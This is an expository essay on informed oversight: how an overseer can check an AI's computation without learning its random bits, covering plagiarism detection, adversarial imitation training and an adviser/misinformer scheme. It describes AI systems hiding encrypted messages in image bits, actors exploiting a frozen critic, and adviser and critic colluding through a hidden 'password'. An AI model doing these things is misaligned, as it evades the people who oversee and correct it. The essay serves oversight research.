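# Verifying What an AI System Computed Without Seeing Its Random Bits

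## Why would an overseer want to know the computation but not the random bits?

Many computer programs, including most modern AI systems, make some of their choices at random. Such a program's output depends on its code, its input, and its random bits, which are the coin flips it draws while running. Verifying a computation without seeing its random bits means checking facts about one run of the program while that run's coin flips stay secret. For instance, an overseer (any person or system that judges or rewards another system's answers) might want to establish, without learning the results of the coin flips, that an AI copied a text. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed the problem in 2016 in connection with training AI systems to imitate people. Cryptographers had worked on closely related problems for decades, and statistical agencies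 that add random noise to their figures also face a version of it.

### How a randomised program reaches an answer

We can write the program as a function A that takes an input x and a string of random bits r and returns an answer y = A(x, r), so x and r together determine y.

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then uses a random number to pick one. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, and the random number, which is between 0 and 1, is 0.72. Numbers up to 0.6 select "cat" and numbers from there to 0.9 select "dog", so the model adds "dog" to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A different random number could have led to quite a different sentence.

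Computers seldom gather that much true randomness. Instead, they stretch a short string, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. John von Neumann's early method, described in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020), was to square a number and keep the middle digits. For example, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227, and 5227 gives 3215 in the same way. Modern generators are far better, but they still produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same seed, so anyone who learns the seed can work out every random bit in the run.

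A trace is the full step-by-step record of one run: the input, the random bits, every intermediate value and the answer. Anyone with the program and a trace can check that the steps lead to the answer. Recovering the random bits from the answer can be much harder. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs, and cryptographers believe that SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into 256 bits, is one. If a program applies such a function to its random bits and outputs the result, nobody can feasibly recover the bits from the answer, even with the code.

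### Bad actions that are easier to do than to detect

Even an overseer more capable than the system it oversees often can't judge the system's answer just by reading it carefully. This is the informed oversight problem. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a system that learns to write novels from a corpus of human ones. The system could copy a novel and reword it with a simple scheme, so that a text search finds nothing, although a person comparing the two books would easily see the plagiarism. Without the original to compare, that person could miss it despite being cleverer than the system. As Taylor and colleagues note, crediting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Here, the system needs only one book to copy, but ruling out copying would in principle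 require comparing the novel with every book the system might have read.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals and papers that language models had written. The experts judged 24% of them to be copies or heavy borrowings, counting only cases that the original researchers confirmed. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which could bias them, though the confirmations partly guard against that. The outright copies had passed an automatic plagiarism check.

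Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, and tested how often models caught the copying. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the copies when given both the proposal and its source, 68.5% when it had to search for the source, and 32.7% from memory alone. The commercial service Turnitin caught none of a subset of 36. Every proposal was a copy, so the test could not measure false alarms, but the drop from 89% suggests that finding the source is harder than comparing the two texts.

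Search has improved since. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which language models blended two to four scientific papers into a new one and entrants had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. The best entry put 85% of the true sources in its top ten. But the organisers had picked test texts that kept recoverable traces of their sources, and every source was in the collection, neither of which an overseer can count on.

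Taylor and colleagues give another example, which they concede is less plausible, where no amount of searching helps. A system generates pictures of cats. A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel as a binary number, and the lowest-order bits of that number make no visible difference. In a picture with no hidden message, these bits would be uniformly random. But the system could use them to store a message for a third party, encrypted with that party's public key. (Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt.) With a suitable encryption scheme, the encrypted message looks just like random bits, so an overseer without the private key, however intelligent, has no effective way to tell whether a picture contains a message.

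Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a 2016 page on a wiki about AI alignment, reduces the cat picture to a one-way function O. The overseer wants a random string that doesn't equal O(111x) for any short x. The system can easily make a forbidden string, and the overseer can't recognise it. A comment under the page points out that x can serve as a short proof that the string is bad, but there is no short proof that a string is good. By contrast, if a system fills in part of a Sudoku grid and asserts that the rest can be completed, the overseer may be unable to check this alone, but the system can prove it by filling in the rest.

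The page also describes the general problem. The system outputs y, and the overseer gives it a reward B(y) but cares about some value U(y). If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as the system itself could make, then a system that seeks reward will, as far as it can tell, also be seeking U. But the system may have information from computing y that the overseer lacks, such as which book it opened.

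Christiano suggested that the system submit a report with its answer, such as a list of the works that a story copies from. Taylor and colleagues see two problems with this. An honest report can lower the story's score, so the system has an incentive to leave things out. It is also unclear what form a report should take if it must expose plagiarism, hidden messages and offences that nobody anticipated.

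The other remedy is for the overseer to look at the computation directly. A trace of the novelist's run would contain the copied book, and a trace of the cat painter's run would contain the encryption step. Reading such a trace is hard when the program is a large neural network. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later discussed a related problem, in which a model may in some sense "know" that someone has tampered with a camera while the people watching the footage do not. Even an overseer who could read traces perfectly would have trouble in one important kind of training.

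### Actor and critic

That kind is imitation training. Taylor and colleagues think that "do what a trusted human would have done" is a plausible goal to give an AI system, since writing out human goals by hand looks impossibly difficult. One can train for this goal by setting two systems against each other. The actor receives a question and writes a human-like answer. The critic receives the question and one answer, written by either the actor or a human, and guesses which of them wrote it. Training rewards the critic for guessing right and the actor for fooling the critic.

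Machine-learning papers usually call the actor a generator and the critic a discriminator. In a common version, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes, the actor's reward for taking action a in situation s is

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)),

where D(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the probability that the human expert took the action. An estimate of 0.1 earns the actor about 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 earns 0.7, and 0.9 earns 2.3. If all goes well, the actor ends up producing answers that the critic can't tell from human ones, and the critic does no better than a coin toss.

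Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* again uses Sudoku as an example. If humans always solve the puzzle, a critic that can check a grid will detect an actor that fails to. But the critic can penalize only the failures it can detect. Taylor and colleagues observe that if the critic can judge grammar but not content, the actor will learn only to write grammatical answers.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models. They trained smaller models to imitate a stronger one, GPT-5-Chat, which took the human's place. Their critic reads only the prompt and the response, and it keeps learning as the actor improves. The largest actor, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on an automatic evaluation where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. When Chi and colleagues froze the critic, the actor began to exploit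 it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. A critic that keeps learning can apparently counter a trick as visible as padding, but it can't counter one that leaves no detectable mark in the text.

Plagiarism may be a trick of that sort, and Taylor's post of 27 June 2016, *Generative adversarial models informed by arguments*, describes the problem this creates. If the critic has no trace of the actor's run, it misses the copying and the actor is rewarded. But giving the critic a trace makes its job "far too easy", because it can conclude that the actor wrote the answer if the trace ends in that answer, and that the human did otherwise.

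The trace can let the critic distinguish even a perfect imitator from the human. Suppose the actor's answers have exactly the same distribution as the human's, and the question has N equally likely answers. The actor runs every time, but the critic sees the actor's answer in half the cases and the human's in the other half. Without the trace, the critic can only guess and errs with probability 1/2. With the trace, it errs only when it is shown the human's answer and that answer matches the actor's, which has probability 1/(2N). This probability is 1/4 for a yes-or-no question, but for an answer of a few paragraphs, N is so large that the critic is practically never wrong.

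The critic is also almost never wrong about a plagiarist. The perfect imitator and the plagiarist both lose nearly every round, so they earn the same reward and training does not favor either one. The critic's verdicts are correct, but they don't measure quality. Blanking out the random bits in the trace does not obviously help, because the later steps depend on them and the last step is the answer.

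Taylor wanted a critic that could learn how the actor reached its answer (which the post calls "logical information") without knowing which random bits the actor drew ("physical information"). To make this possible, the post proposes adding two agents, an adviser and a misinformer.

### Random bits that protect something

In imitation training, the only reason to hide the random bits is that revealing them would undermine the training. In other settings, people have a direct interest in keeping them secret. The best-developed case is differential privacy, a family of methods for publishing statistics about people. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as adding random "noise" to data in a way that obscures the identity of individuals.

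Suppose 412 people in a survey have some illness. The statistician flips 100 coins, gets 57 heads, which is 7 more than the average, and adds 7 to the count before publishing it as 419. If the statistician also published the coin flips, any reader could subtract the 7 and recover the exact count, and an attacker with enough exact counts can work out facts about individuals. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, for the 2020 census. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* estimated that this required roughly 90 terabytes of random bytes, to protect data that would fit in a few tens of gigabytes.

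However, secret noise also lets a dishonest publisher hide tampering. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) illustrates this with a vote on pizza toppings. Whoever counts the votes can leave out some of the voters, or choose the noise so that pineapple wins, and then blame any discrepancy on the noise. Nobody can refute this without seeing the noise, and revealing it would defeat its purpose. Noise can cause disputes even when the publisher is honest. The state of Alabama sued in 2021 over the inaccuracies that differential privacy introduces into census data.

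A company that sells access to a language model may have a similar reason for secrecy. It can use a secret key to generate the random numbers for sampling tokens, for example to add a statistical watermark that lets it recognise the model's text later. Revealing the numbers behind one answer might do little harm, but anyone who had the key could forge the watermark on text the model didn't generate.

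### What there is to verify

An overseer who can't see the random bits may still want to verify that the stated program ran, that the bits were drawn fairly, and that the run had or lacked some particular property. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

An overseer who doubts the program worries that the operator ran a different program from the one it announced. For example, a vote counter might leave out some voters, or a company might bill for a large model and answer with a small one.

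The random bits can be chosen unfairly even when the program is the right one. Suppose a legitimate program paints a cat and copies its random bits into the lowest-order positions of the picture. If it receives an encrypted message in place of random bits, every step of the trace is still correct, and y = A(x, r) holds exactly. The only fault is where r came from. Similarly, a vote counter could apply the published formula but choose the noise to get the result they want.

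The plagiarised novel can pass both of these checks. The program may be the one its makers announced, and its bits may be fair coin flips, but the novel is still a copy because the program copies when given that input. The overseer needs to know what happened during the run, and how hard that is depends a good deal on whether the aim is to show that copying occurred or that it didn't. Someone can show that the novel is a copy by comparing it with the original, without using the random bits, but to show that it isn't a copy of anything, someone has to vouch for the whole run.

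## What separates logical information from physical information?

Taylor drew the distinction in a single sentence and defined neither term. For physical information, Claude Shannon's information theory supplies a natural definition. Shannon measured uncertainty about a random quantity X by its entropy,

H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where P(X) is the probability of the value that occurs and E is the average over all values. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a string R of 1,000 fair flips has 1,000 bits. If H(R | M) is the entropy that remains after someone reads a message M, then the message carries

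I(R; M) = H(R) − H(R | M)

bits of physical information about the random bits. A list of the first 20 flips carries 20 bits, and a message that would have read the same whatever the flips were carries none. The overseer already has the program, the input and the answer, so what counts is how much M adds to those.

A fact is logical if it has only one possible value, and so zero entropy, once the program, the input and the answer are fixed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shannon's theory assigns information only to random things, so it does not count learning such a fact as gaining information. But people learn such facts all the time, because nobody can work out every consequence of what they already know.

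*Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) gives two examples. If Alice flips n coins and sends Bob the results, Bob receives n bits of information, but he could have produced equally random bits by flipping his own coins. If she sends him the prime factors of a large number he already has, he receives zero bits of information, because the number determines its factors, but he can now do calculations he couldn't feasibly do before.

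### The one-way function with numbers

Arbital's forbidden strings, which equal O(111x) for some short x, show how large the gap between logical and physical information can be. Let O be SHA-256 and let x be any string of at most 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 such strings, about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The overseer receives a 256-bit string y and wants to know whether y = O(111x) for some such x.

The value of y determines whether any x works, so the answer has zero entropy given y. But if SHA-256 is as hard to invert as cryptographers believe, the overseer can do little better than try the strings one by one. At a trillion tries a second this would take about 80 billion years, and a billion such machines would still need 80 years.

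Now suppose the overseer somehow knew that y came from 256 fair coin flips. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of y and fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them are forbidden, so a fair draw is forbidden with probability below 2⁻¹⁵⁵, or about 2 in 10⁴⁷. The overseer could be practically certain that y is allowed without trying any x or learning how the system gathered or combined its coin flips.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the system cheated by picking a random 100-bit x and outputting y = O(111x). The outputs of O look like random strings to anyone with realistic computing power, so the estimate stays at 1% whatever y is. With unlimited computing power, the overseer could try every x, and the estimate would move to 0 or very nearly 100%. The overseer therefore lacks logical information, which further observation of y can't provide.

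A system that used a forbidden string could prove it by revealing x, but if it drew x at random, this gives away up to 100 random bits. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this loss, because it convinces the checker of a statement and reveals nothing else. For a system that did not use a forbidden string, Arbital suggests rewarding it for generating its string in a provably random way, but expresses doubt that this generalises to very different problems. That doubt seems right. Fair random bits settle the question here only because forbidden strings are a tiny fraction of all strings, whereas a program that copies novels will still copy them when its random bits are fair.

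### Probabilities for facts that can't be otherwise

Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who gives every theorem probability 1. The overseer's 1% estimate breaks this rule once y is on the table, and researchers have tried to work out what rules a reasoner with limited time should follow instead. Paul Christiano proposed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of formal logic and updates them on observations. As MIRI's *New report* (2014) explains, the main difficulty was to relax the demand for logical consistency without losing useful inferences. (MIRI is the institute where Taylor worked.)

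Christiano returned to the problem in Arbital's *Learning and logic*, which discusses updating on "logical observations", meaning logical facts the reasoner has observed to be true. The page sketches a game between two trained programs. The first assigns probabilities to sentences, and the second is rewarded for finding inconsistencies in them. For example, the probability of φ should equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ", and every logical observation should have probability 1. The second program can force the first to be right about the result of a computation by going through the steps one at a time.

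This is close to what an overseer would want from a helper who can read traces. But the challenger can always find another inconsistency, so the first program becomes reliable only on the kinds of questions the challenger tends to ask. Christiano had no principled way to make the challenger ask relevant questions, and was unsure whether a clean theory of logical uncertainty exists.

In February 2016, four months before Taylor's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to measure logical information directly in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016). Benson-Tilsen imagined a good predictor with a list K of results it already knows. To measure how informative computation X is about computation Y, one compares the predictor's probabilities for Y before and after adding the result of X to K.

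Logical information behaves differently from Shannon's measure. Let X and Y be two unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 when exactly one of them outputs 1. If X and Y were fair coin flips, learning Y would reveal nothing about Z. But when they are computations, a predictor given the value of Y can use all its computation on X, so the probability it assigns to the correct value of Z might rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

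One hope was to limit an agent's logical information about some protected subject, such as the people who approve its plans. An overseer would let the agent run only computations that are uninformative about that subject, so that it could do useful work without learning to manipulate those people. TsviBT concluded that this doesn't work. If a predictor is strong enough to compute the protected subject, no computation gives it new information about the subject, so it would approve everything. A weaker predictor needs more time as K grows, just to read K, and eventually has enough time to compute the subject too. Each refusal also reveals to the agent that the refused computation bears on the subject. And an agent can hardly find plans that people will like without learning something about their preferences.

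Another flaw, which matters more for Taylor's distinction, is that ordinary observations can carry logical information, as TsviBT notes. For example, someone who watches a reliable computer print the result of a calculation learns a mathematical fact. So we can't classify messages as physical or logical by their source. How much logical information a message carries also depends on the reader. A critic who has never seen the original learns a lot from a plagiarism report, while one who has already found it learns nothing.

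### Knowledge as what one could not have computed

The cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had drawn much the same distinction three decades earlier, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). In the older approach to studying knowledge, everybody has infinite computing power, but some people lack access to an event, such as a coin flip that only a few people saw. In theirs, everybody can see the object in question but has limited computing power. On their account, a message conveys knowledge if it transmits the result of "a computation that we cannot perform ourselves".

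They explain the idea with a reporter who is considering phoning a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could make up conversations alone that look just like the real ones, the call would provide no knowledge. If the reporter could produce a realistic conversation only one time in four, the call may provide up to two bits of knowledge. In general, a conversation conveys at most k bits if someone working alone can imitate it well enough that no efficient test can tell the two apart with an advantage above 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

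That formula turned out to be flawed for every k above zero. Goldreich and Petrank consider a prover who half the time reveals a route that visits every point in a network once, and otherwise sends nothing. Such a route can be extremely hard to find, yet the formula gives at most one bit of knowledge, the same as for a prover who only confirms that a route exists. In their preferred replacement, a conversation conveys at most k bits of knowledge if a helper who sends only k bits could have let the listener efficiently compute anything they can efficiently compute afterwards. A message then can't convey more bits of knowledge than it contains.

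This is a good definition of what Taylor wanted the critic to gain, but it also exposes a problem with the definitions at the start of this section. Although random bits convey no knowledge on their own, the ones used to produce a particular answer may. If the program outputs y = O(r), the overseer can't feasibly find r, so sending r would convey knowledge. And if only one r gives that y, then r has zero entropy given y, so it counts as a logical fact even though it is supposed to stay hidden.

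When a language model runs from a seed, the text it writes normally determines that seed. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens from a 256-bit seed, and each token choice has about one bit of entropy. A wrong seed would reproduce the whole text with a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and there are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so almost certainly just one fits. An observer with unlimited computing power could find it from the prompt, the model and the text. The seed stays secret only because the search takes too much computation, so a useful definition of physical information must also take the observer's computing power into account.

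### Measures for observers with limited computing power

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built such a limit into Shannon's definitions. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise, log₂ 1/P(Y), that any rule in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. The V-information from X to Y is then

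I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

that is, how much X helps this particular observer predict Y. If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's measure again.

Intercepted, encrypted messages contain as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text does. But their V-information about those plans is close to zero for an observer who can't break the code, and decrypting them raises it. Processing data can therefore increase its V-information about something else, though it can never increase its Shannon information.

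In the SHA-256 example, suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the system's output y is a random string or O(111x) for a random 100-bit x. Then y carries almost exactly one bit of Shannon information about the coin flip, but practically no V-information for any realistic overseer. If someone supplies x whenever it exists, the V-information rises to one bit. Similarly, a plagiarism report makes a fact about a text usable without changing the text.

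These figures are averages over many cases, but an overseer has to judge one answer at a time. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases as a common scale for comparisons. The score can be negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input, so a misleading report would presumably score below zero.

But V-information is meaningful only for a population of questions with varying answers, not for a single fixed fact. The definition requires that if V contains a rule that answers "yes" with certainty for some input, it also contains a rule that does so for every input. When there is only one question and its answer is yes, the second rule predicts it perfectly without using the input.

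Finzi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by charging for the length of the rule. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

(length of the program) + (average surprise at the data, given the program).

At the minimum, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the structure an observer with that much time can extract. The second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

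A generator that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits produces output with a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure and the observer is limited to efficient computation, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. For that observer, a deterministic program has in effect created almost a million bits of randomness.

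They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of simple deterministic systems, each a row of 64 black or white cells that a fixed rule updates 48 times. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, which has low epiplexity and low entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results they could not distinguish from random ones. Their predictions for rule 54, which has high epiplexity, kept improving during training.

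Taylor's distinction between logical and physical information is different from the distinction between epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. In Rule 30, for example, the first row determines the last, so the last row is a purely logical fact about the first, yet it counts entirely as time-bounded entropy.

Another experiment with rule 30 is closer to the overseer's problem. A model learned to predict the result of 8 updates from the starting row as well as Shannon's theory allows, but it fell persistently short of the theoretical limit when it had to recover the starting row from the result. If the starting row represents the random bits and the result represents the answer, this is a small example of random bits that stay hidden even though the answer constrains them.

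None of this gives the overseer a way to measure a single run. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks on large datasets, and their more rigorous method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than ordinary training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a follow-up that tries to use epiplexity as a training goal, notes that neither standard estimate provides a low-compute signal from each batch of data.

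### Copying is partly physical

Taylor's own example also doesn't fit neatly into the split between logical and physical information. "This answer was copied" is a statement about one run, and whether it is true may depend on the random bits. For example, if a program flips a coin and copies a stored text on heads but composes something on tails, anyone who learns that it copied also learns the result of the flip.

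How much this adds to what the overseer already has depends on the answer. If the answer is a 300-page novel that matches a stored one word for word, composing could not plausibly have produced it, so the answer shows that the coin came up heads. Copying is then a logical fact for all practical purposes. If the answer is instead a proverb that appears in 1 in 100 copying runs and 1 in 300 composing runs, the probability that the program copied, given the answer, is 3/4. That leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, which only the random bits can resolve.

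Whether the proverb matches a line in a certain book is a logical question that anyone with the book can check, but whether the program took the line from that book is partly a physical one. For long or distinctive passages, a match is overwhelming evidence of copying, which is why a plagiarism report can be so useful. For short passages, an overseer who wants to know about copying must accept learning something about the random bits, but can limit how much a report reveals.

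### A report of k bits reveals at most k bits

The limit follows from an argument about guessing. Suppose someone who reads a k-bit report can guess all n random bits with probability p. Someone who hasn't seen the report can pick k bits at random, which will match the real report with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and then guess in the same way. This person succeeds with probability at least p/2ᵏ. But nobody can guess n fair coin flips with probability above 2⁻ⁿ, so p is at most 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ. Reading the report therefore removes at most k of the n bits of uncertainty.

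The argument still holds if both guessers have the program, the input and the answer. It also holds when an observer with unlimited computing power could find the seed, because making up k bits takes hardly any computing power. A k-bit report therefore multiplies a realistic attacker's chance of guessing the seed from the answer by at most 2ᵏ.

Cryptographers state the result in terms of min-entropy, which is log₂ of one over the probability of the likeliest value. With C for everything the reader already has, *An Improved Robust Fuzzy Extractor* (2008) gives a lemma that implies

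H̃(R | M, C) ≥ H̃(R | C) − k

for any message M with at most 2ᵏ possible values. H̃ is an average min-entropy: one first averages the reader's chance of guessing R and then takes the logarithm.

*Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, shows why the order of averaging and converting to bits matters. Suppose a message reveals all of a 1,000-bit secret half the time and none of it otherwise. Averaging the remaining uncertainty in bits gives 500, which looks secure even though an attacker can guess the secret more than half the time. Averaging the attacker's chances of guessing correctly and then converting to bits gives slightly less than one bit.

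Because the bound is an average, a rare message can reveal more bits than it contains. If a program copies only when ten coin flips all come up heads, the one-bit message "it copied" reveals all ten. This happens in 1 run in 1,024, and in the other runs the message "it didn't copy" reveals about 0.001 bits. *Fuzzy Extractors* also shows that the chance of the remaining min-entropy being more than 10 bits below the average figure is at most 1 in 1,024.

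A report that names one book in a library of 100 million takes 27 bits. If the run used a 256-bit seed that was otherwise unguessable, at least 229 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, which is more than enough to keep the seed unguessable. But ten such reports about runs that share a seed total 270 bits, which is more than the seed's 256, so the bound no longer guarantees that any uncertainty remains.

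The bound also doesn't restrict which bits leak. For the statistician who hid a survey count behind 100 coin flips, a 7-bit report can state the number of heads. That reveals the exact survey count, even though it leaves at least 93 bits of uncertainty about the individual flips.

Imitation training is even more sensitive. Suppose the actor imitates the human perfectly, and the critic receives a k-bit report on the actor's run from someone who doesn't know which answer the critic will see. The most damaging report is a k-bit fingerprint of the actor's answer, because no other k-bit report lowers the critic's error rate further. As with a full trace, the critic then errs only when it sees the human's answer and that answer's fingerprint happens to match, which has probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. That error rate is a quarter with one bit and about 1 in 2,000 with ten. A 27-bit report that hardly weakens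 a seed could therefore ruin this kind of training.

A report that the overseer can check has less room for a fingerprint. Suppose the overseer accepts a report only if the book it names matches the answer, and the writer must name a book whenever one matches. If exactly one book in the library matches, the answer and the library determine the report, so its 27 bits carry no physical information beyond the answer. If eight editions match, the choice among them can carry up to three bits. In general, a report can leak at most log₂ of the number of reports that would pass the check, counting silence as one of them if the rules allow it.

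## Can rival advisers inform the overseer without exposing the random bits?

A checkable report can expose a copied novel while revealing little about the random bits, but the system that copied the novel has an incentive not to write one. A commenter on Arbital's informed oversight page asked how to elicit arguments against an answer. Taylor's 2016 scheme assigns the job of providing them to a separate agent, which is rewarded when a fault is revealed. The scheme also gives that agent an opponent, so that the critic can't simply accept the agent's claims.

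### Four agents

Taylor's scheme keeps the actor and critic from ordinary imitation training, but the critic also exchanges messages with two more agents, an adviser and a misinformer. Both of these agents know who wrote the answer and can see the actor's internal state, including its random bits.

| Agent | What it sees | When training rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The question | The critic takes its answer for a human's |
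| Critic | The question, one answer, and messages from two agents it can't tell apart | It guesses the author correctly |
| Adviser | The question, the answer, its author, and the actor's internal state | The critic guesses right |
| Misinformer | The same as the adviser | The critic guesses wrong |

If the critic knew which agent was the adviser, the adviser could name the author and the critic would always be right. A full trace would also make the critic always right. When the critic can't tell the two agents apart, the misinformer can cancel any bare assertion by making the opposite one. The critic then gets one claim of "actor" and one of "human" in every round and learns nothing from them.

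This cancelling also protects the random bits. Suppose the adviser sends a 27-bit fingerprint of the answer that the actor produced in this round. That would ruin the training if the critic trusted the adviser, but the misinformer can send a fingerprint too. If a human wrote the answer the critic sees, the adviser's fingerprint doesn't match it and the misinformer sends one that does. If the actor wrote it, the adviser's fingerprint matches and the misinformer sends one that doesn't. Either way, the critic sees one match and one mismatch. The same goes for any other statement about the run that the misinformer could equally well have made up.

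Keeping the two agents indistinguishable may be difficult. The adviser and the critic are rewarded for the same outcome, so training could lead them to a kind of password, such as an odd turn of phrase in the adviser's messages. The misinformer would soon learn to copy a fixed phrase, but it might not manage one that changes from round to round by a rule it has no access to. A natural remedy is to have one model play both parts, so that whatever the adviser learns is also available to the misinformer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this in a related game, where the same model is assigned either a correct or an incorrect answer to argue for, with equal probability.

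### A copied chapter and a human one

Suppose the actor rewords a chapter of an obscure novel, whereas a human would have written something new. The adviser finds the novel in the actor's internal state and sends the critic its title and a list of matching passages. The critic compares the texts, sees that they match, and concludes that the actor wrote the answer. The passages still match even if the misinformer protests or accuses the actor of copying another book.

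Now suppose a human wrote the chapter. The misinformer has no copied novel to name in a plagiarism report, and if it names one anyway, the critic disregards the report because the texts don't match. The adviser can't send a short proof that the chapter isn't a copy of anything, because no such proof exists. But a competent adviser would have sent a report if the actor had copied, so the lack of a valid report is itself some evidence that a human wrote the chapter.

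The scheme can also expose the message hidden in the cat picture. The adviser can see the message and the random bits used to encrypt it, and sends both to the critic. The critic repeats the encryption with the third party's public key and gets exactly the lowest-order bits of the picture. If those bits had been truly random, the misinformer could not feasibly have found a message and random bits that encrypt to them. The adviser's report reveals some of the actor's random bits, but only the ones the actor used to hide the message.

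### From 50% to 60%

Suppose that human and actor answers are equally likely, the actor plagiarises 20% of the time, humans never do, and the answers are otherwise indistinguishable. On average, 100 rounds then contain 50 human answers, 40 original answers by the actor and 10 plagiarised ones. Without the adviser's reports, the critic is right half the time. With them, the critic gets all 10 plagiarised answers right because the adviser exposes them. Its best guess for the other 90 is "human", which is right 50 times, so its accuracy rises to 60%.

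The usual reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the critic's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer. For an exposed copy, D is 0, so the actor gets no reward. For its other answers, D is 50/90 and the reward is about 0.81, so the actor averages 0.65 over all its answers. An actor that never copied would get 0.69 on each answer, so the reward favours not copying, though the difference is modest on average.

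All this assumes the adviser can read the actor's internal state well enough to find the copying. If it finds only half of the copies, the critic's accuracy rises to just 55%. The actor still has a reason to stop copying, because a copied answer then earns half as much on average as an original one.

Human plagiarism also weakens the effect. If humans copy in 5% of their answers and the misinformer reports every case, a valid report no longer proves that the actor wrote the answer, and the critic's accuracy is 57.5%. Once the actor copies as often as humans do, the penalty disappears. But the misinformer can't inspect a human's internal state the way the adviser inspects the actor's, so it has to search for the human's sources. If it misses them, training will push the actor to copy less than humans do, which an overseer might welcome even though the actor would no longer be imitating humans.

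### When the adviser sends the whole trace

Taylor pointed out a more serious failure. Whenever the actor wrote the answer, the adviser can send the critic the complete trace, including the random bits. The critic can then run the actor's program on those bits and see that it produces the answer, so contradicting the adviser won't help the misinformer. To make the critic err, the misinformer has to forge a trace for a human's answer by finding plausible random bits that would have led the actor to write the same thing.

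If the misinformer can always forge a valid trace for a human answer, the critic sees a valid trace in every round and learns nothing from it. The critic can identify every answer correctly by checking for a valid trace if the misinformer can never forge one. Suppose the actor is a perfect imitator and the misinformer can forge traces for 90% of human answers. In 100 rounds, split evenly between actor and human answers, the critic sees a real trace 50 times, a forged one 45 times, and none 5 times. If it answers "actor" whenever there is a trace and "human" otherwise, it is right 55 times. The actor then loses some reward even though there is nothing wrong with its answers.

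The misinformer can efficiently forge a trace if the actor uses a reversible computation, meaning a randomised program for which one can efficiently find plausible random bits from the output alone, but not if the actor puts its random bits through a one-way function and outputs the result. The scheme therefore penalises actors for using computations that aren't reversible, however good their answers are. Variational autoencoders, another family of methods for training systems to imitate data, have a similar restriction, which Taylor and colleagues call "a fairly strict limitation". Taylor wasn't sure that the new scheme was substantially different from variational autoencoders.

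A limit on message length wouldn't solve this. If the actor runs from a 256-bit seed, the critic can reproduce the whole trace from that seed, which is shorter than most plagiarism reports.

Another possible fix, which Taylor doesn't discuss, is to withhold the actor's program from the critic. The critic could still check a plagiarism report, which requires only the two texts, but it couldn't check a trace. The adviser might send the program along with the trace, but the misinformer could send a fake program that prints the human's answer. This protection might not last, because the critic learns after each round whether it guessed right and could eventually recognise the real program.

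### What the critic rewards and what it misses

The critic has to work out whether a human or the actor wrote an answer, not whether the answer is good. Suppose the actor plagiarises in 2% of its answers and uses a harmless phrase that humans never use in 30%. The critic can reach 65% accuracy from the phrase alone, and reports of plagiarism raise that only to 65.7%, so most of the pressure on the actor is unrelated to copying. Training would also penalise an answer for being better than any human's. If the actor factors a number that no human could factor, the adviser can point this out and the critic can confirm it by multiplying the factors. The critic also has no reason to object to faults that humans share.

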